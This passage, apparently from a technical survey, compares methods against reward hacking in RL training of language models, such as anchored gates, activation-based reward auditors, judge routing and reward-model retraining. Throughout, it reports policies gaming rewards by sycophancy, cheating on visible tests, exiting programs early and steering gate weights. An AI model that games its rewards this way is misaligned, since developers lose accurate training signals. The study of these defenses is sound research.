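A response-dependent gate is safer if it can only reduce a score. Let b be a base score that is never negative, and let the gate g return a number between 0 and 1:

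R(x, y) = g(x, y) · b(x, y)

A response can't get more than its base score, however well the policy manipulates g. If the gate instead moves weight between members, the limit is the highest score any member gives. With the uniform mean as the base, B can get at most 0.55, compared with up to 0.9 under a gate that moves weight.

This ceiling doesn't guarantee the right ranking. A's base score is 0.65, so if the gate keeps 80% of A's score and all of B's, B still wins by 0.55 to 0.52. But B can win only if the gate wrongly cuts A's score by a larger percentage than B's. If a developer multiplies the original gated score by g instead of the base score, B's ceiling stays at 0.83, because the policy can still change the weights used to compute that score.

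#### Trust-Anchored Gating

The correctness gate in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, published in October 2026 under the name Trust-Anchored Gating, withholds reward in this way. It pays an auxiliary reward only if the response also earns the anchor reward:

R = R_anchor · (1 + Σₖ λₖ · Rₖ) / (1 + Σₖ λₖ)

The sums run over the auxiliary rewards Rₖ, and λₖ sets the value of each. Suppose the anchor is correctness, the only auxiliary reward is brevity, and λ is 1. A wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it is brief, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a brief correct answer earns 1.

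The paper's theorem covers the simple model with a careful and a careless style, plus a style that earns nothing. If the careful style is correct more often than the careless one, an idealized version of GRPO brings the probability of the careful style to 1, for any positive λ and any starting policy that gives each style some probability. This happens because a response that earns only the auxiliary reward scores 0, the lowest possible score, so its standardized reward is never positive.

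The theorem describes long-run behavior, which can take many updates to appear. In one calculation where the two styles were almost equally good, the careful style took 1.2 million updates to reach 99%. The proof also assumes two rewards, each either 0 or 1, and an anchor that measures the primary goal.

On mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with the gate reached a pass@4 of 0.581, compared with 0.220 when trained on the average of the two rewards. The same model scored 0.634 when trained on correctness alone, so the gate gave up only about 5 percentage points in exchange for shorter answers. On a programming task, the auxiliary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Training on the average of the rewards produced programs that mostly exited immediately, and pass@4 fell to 0.108. With the gate it was 0.585, close to the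 0.593 from training on correctness alone.

If it isn't obvious which reward should be the anchor, *Multi-Reward Hacking* proposes training briefly on each reward separately, then picking the one whose policy moved least from the starting model. Movement is measured as KL divergence per token on the trained policy's own responses. The idea is that shortcuts are usually rare in the starting model, so a policy that learns one has to move far. In every setting, the policies trained on the auxiliary reward moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the test picked correctness.

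This test could fail for an ensemble of reward models. If the starting model often makes up vivid details, a policy trained against the lenient member doesn't have to change much, so the test could pick that member as the anchor.

The formula also applies to the continuous scores that reward models give, although the experiments did not cover them. With the strict member as anchor and λ = 1, A gets 0.6 · 1.7/2 = 0.51 and B gets 0.2 · 1.9/2 = 0.19. With the lenient member as anchor, A leads by only 0.56 to 0.54. If the strict member is the anchor but mistakenly gives B a score of 0.8, B gets 0.76, compared with A's 0.51.

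An anchor that almost never gives a reward causes a different failure. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) trained a search agent on a plain sum of correctness and behavior rewards. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Doubling the maximum response length did not prevent a later collapse. Verma reports that the smooth correctness gate described earlier stopped the exploitation.

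Verma warns, however, that if the model rarely gets an answer even partly right, the gate stays closed almost all the time and training has nothing to reinforce. The remedies are to fine-tune on examples first, give partial credit, or start with easier tasks. Removing the behavior rewards also failed, as a run trained on the correctness measure alone collapsed into repeated tool calls by about step 600. These are one developer's experiments on small models, so they show how these failures can happen but are weaker evidence of how common they are.

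#### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Many open-ended tasks have no reward as reliable as a correctness check. For these tasks, the auditor in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (February 2026) can serve as the gate, because it scales down the reward of suspected exploits. It detects them from the reward model's internal activations instead of its score. This matters because good responses and exploits had nearly the same average score in the paper's tests, 0.91 and 0.89.

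At the chosen settings, genuine responses kept 78% to 82% of their reward, and exploits kept 5% to 7%. If A kept 80% of its original score from the gate and B kept 6% of its own, A would score 0.50 and B would score 0.05.

The auditor also made mistakes, missing 5% to 9% of exploits and wrongly flagging 4% to 7% of genuine responses. If it mistook B for a genuine response and left it 80% of its reward, B would earn 0.66 and beat A. Suppose 1% of responses resemble B and the auditor misses 8.6% of them. At 256 responses per step, about one undetected exploit appears every five steps. If those exploits share a style, training can make that style more common, and the original miss rate no longer applies to the policy's responses.

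The training results are encouraging. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary PPO raised the rate of sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) from 34.1% to 67.6%, while the audited reward kept it at 36.4%. In a coding task where the model could cheat on visible tests, the policy trained with ordinary PPO cheated 56.9% of the time. The policy trained with the audited reward cheated 18.4% of the time, still far above the starting model's 3.8%.

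The method needs access to the reward model's activations, and training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs. The best value of γ, the exponent on the auditor's confidence, was 2 for sycophancy and length bias but 3 for coding, and higher values began to suppress good responses. Protection also transferred poorly between some tasks. An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced cheating in code only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%.

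### Send uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also use more compute on the comparisons that the reward model is likely to get wrong. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicts the difference in reward between two responses to a prompt. The model also outputs an uncertainty estimate, which grows as the pair becomes less like its training data. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, compares the responses instead.

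On RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer style over substance, the small model was right on 68.0% of pairs. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 81.9%. Sending the same number of pairs chosen at random gave 77.1%, and sending every pair gave 88.1%. Sending only the uncertain pairs took 3,007 seconds, compared with 518 for the small model alone and 5,642 for DeepSeek-R1 on every pair.

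The gains in reinforcement learning were smaller. Policies trained with DeepSeek-R1 judging 18.3% of pairs won 29.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Policies trained with random routing at a similar rate won 28.5%, and those trained without routing won 28.1%.

Pairs that a reward model ranks wrongly but confidently never reach the stronger judge. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, routing 44% of all pairs left accuracy at 65.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 78.9%. In the example, the lenient member scores B 0.2 higher than A. The stronger judge can correct this ranking and make A win, but only if the lenient member is uncertain. B still wins if it resembles the fiction in that member's training data closely enough to make the member confident.

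Xu and colleagues' method of combining the two evaluators also gives the policy an incentive to steer which one scores its responses. They convert DeepSeek-R1's verdict into a reward difference by taking the log-odds of a probability close to 0 or 1, which gives a large number. At a probability of 0.99, the difference is 4.6. Suppose both evaluators agree that a response is worse than its rival, and the small model's reward difference is 0.4. The response loses by 0.4 if the pair looks familiar and by 4.6 if it doesn't. The policy can therefore reduce its losses by making bad responses look familiar, even if both evaluators still rank the responses correctly. This incentive follows from the formula, but the experiments did not test for it. Putting both evaluators on a common scale would shrink it.

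### Retrain the reward models on what the policy now writes

Correcting the members removes the policy's reason to steer the weights. If retraining lowers the lenient member's score for B from 0.9 to ℓ and B's weights stay the same, B's gated score is 0.02 + 0.9·ℓ. B loses to A once ℓ falls below about 0.67. A complete correction, to 0.2, would give B a score of 0.2 under any weights.

The most direct way is to collect new labels on current responses, but this is expensive. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the original preference pairs and give more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the weight in the reward model's training loss is

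[π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x)] / [π₀(y_w | x) · π₀(y_l | x)]

where π is the current policy and π₀ the model that wrote the pairs. They train the policy for 100,000 samples, retrain the reward model with these weights, and repeat.

In three runs on a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the final summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time on average, according to the gold reward model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. However, the reweighting may not explain most of this gain. Raw weights vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which means a pair that has become a million times as likely counts only 1.4% more.

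The full method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. In a single-run comparison, PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with only the new penalty reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. Most of the improvement in the first round therefore came from changing the penalty.

Reweighting cannot correct the lenient member's error if no original pair contains a response like B, because there is no such pair to give more weight to. The method also requires the probabilities that the original model gave to its responses, which a developer using a public dataset may not have.

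Searching for exploits can supply the missing examples. In the auditing experiments, one reward model was retrained on responses from the model that had learned to exploit it. Policies trained against the retrained reward model were sycophantic 43.1% of the time, compared with 67.6% for PPO and 36.4% with the auditor. For a gated ensemble, the developer should retrain the gate on the same examples. Otherwise, the gate may keep sending responses to a member whose strengths have changed.

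### Penalize responses outside the training data

A developer who can't correct a reward model can discourage the policy from writing text that the reward model never learned to judge. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its preference data. They count a token as supported if the model gives it a nonzero probability in context. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so in practice a developer needs a small cutoff.

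During PPO, the method gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value (the total reward expected from that point on). A policy that writes only supported tokens gets the same values as in ordinary training. Unlike a KL penalty, the method doesn't penalize a policy for moving toward text that the reward model scores accurately.

The proxy reward model was more accurate on supported responses, agreeing with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons involving them and 58.10% of those involving unsupported responses. Dai and colleagues tested proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. At each size, their method reached the highest gold reward, ahead of a KL penalty and of four-member ensembles that used the worst-case score or a variance penalty. Most of the other methods showed overoptimization.

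This method might not catch B. An invented anecdote consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order, and the data of a member trained on fiction contain many texts like it. The anecdote is a bad response because it follows a factual question. The check takes the prompt into account, but if the fiction member's data contain no factual questions, the prompt itself is unfamiliar, and Dai and colleagues note that there may then be no supported response. They leave the extension to several reward models for future work. A gated ensemble could count a response as supported only if the data of every member with substantial weight support it.

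### When a plain mean or minimum is the better choice

A gate is worth using only if the ensemble ranks the policy's new responses better with it than with fixed weights. A lead of 2 percentage points over the uniform mean on 400 labeled pairs may be due to chance, so the developer would be accepting the risk that the policy steers the weights in return for a benefit that may not exist. The uniform mean is then the better choice, provided that the members share a scale and judge the same thing about equally well. It did best or close to best in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. It was also the hardest ensemble to beat in those by Fu and Xue, whose own method removed a router by merging its experts.

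Adding accurate members makes the mean more robust. With one strict and one lenient member, B gets the higher mean score once the lenient member scores it above 1.1. With four strict members and one lenient one, that member's score would have to exceed 2.3. But averaging doesn't help with errors the members share. In the auditing experiments, an averaged ensemble lowered sycophancy only from 67.6% to 49.8%, and the helpfulness score fell from 79.2 to 66.9.

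The worst-case score suits tasks where overrating a bad response does much more harm than underrating a good one, and where at least one member usually gives the bad response a low score. Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels support using it when single members make large errors.

Taking the minimum score works poorly for specialists, as the coding example shows. The general member scores the code 0.3 and the coding member scores the vague description 0.3, so both responses end up with 0.3 and the comparison provides no training signal. The minimum can also fail when the rewards measure different goals. *Multi-Reward Hacking* tested the minimum of correctness and brevity, which is high only if an answer is both correct and short. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.219 on pass@4, no better than with the average. It had learned to write bare guesses about nine tokens long, because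 a short guess that happened to be right received the full reward.
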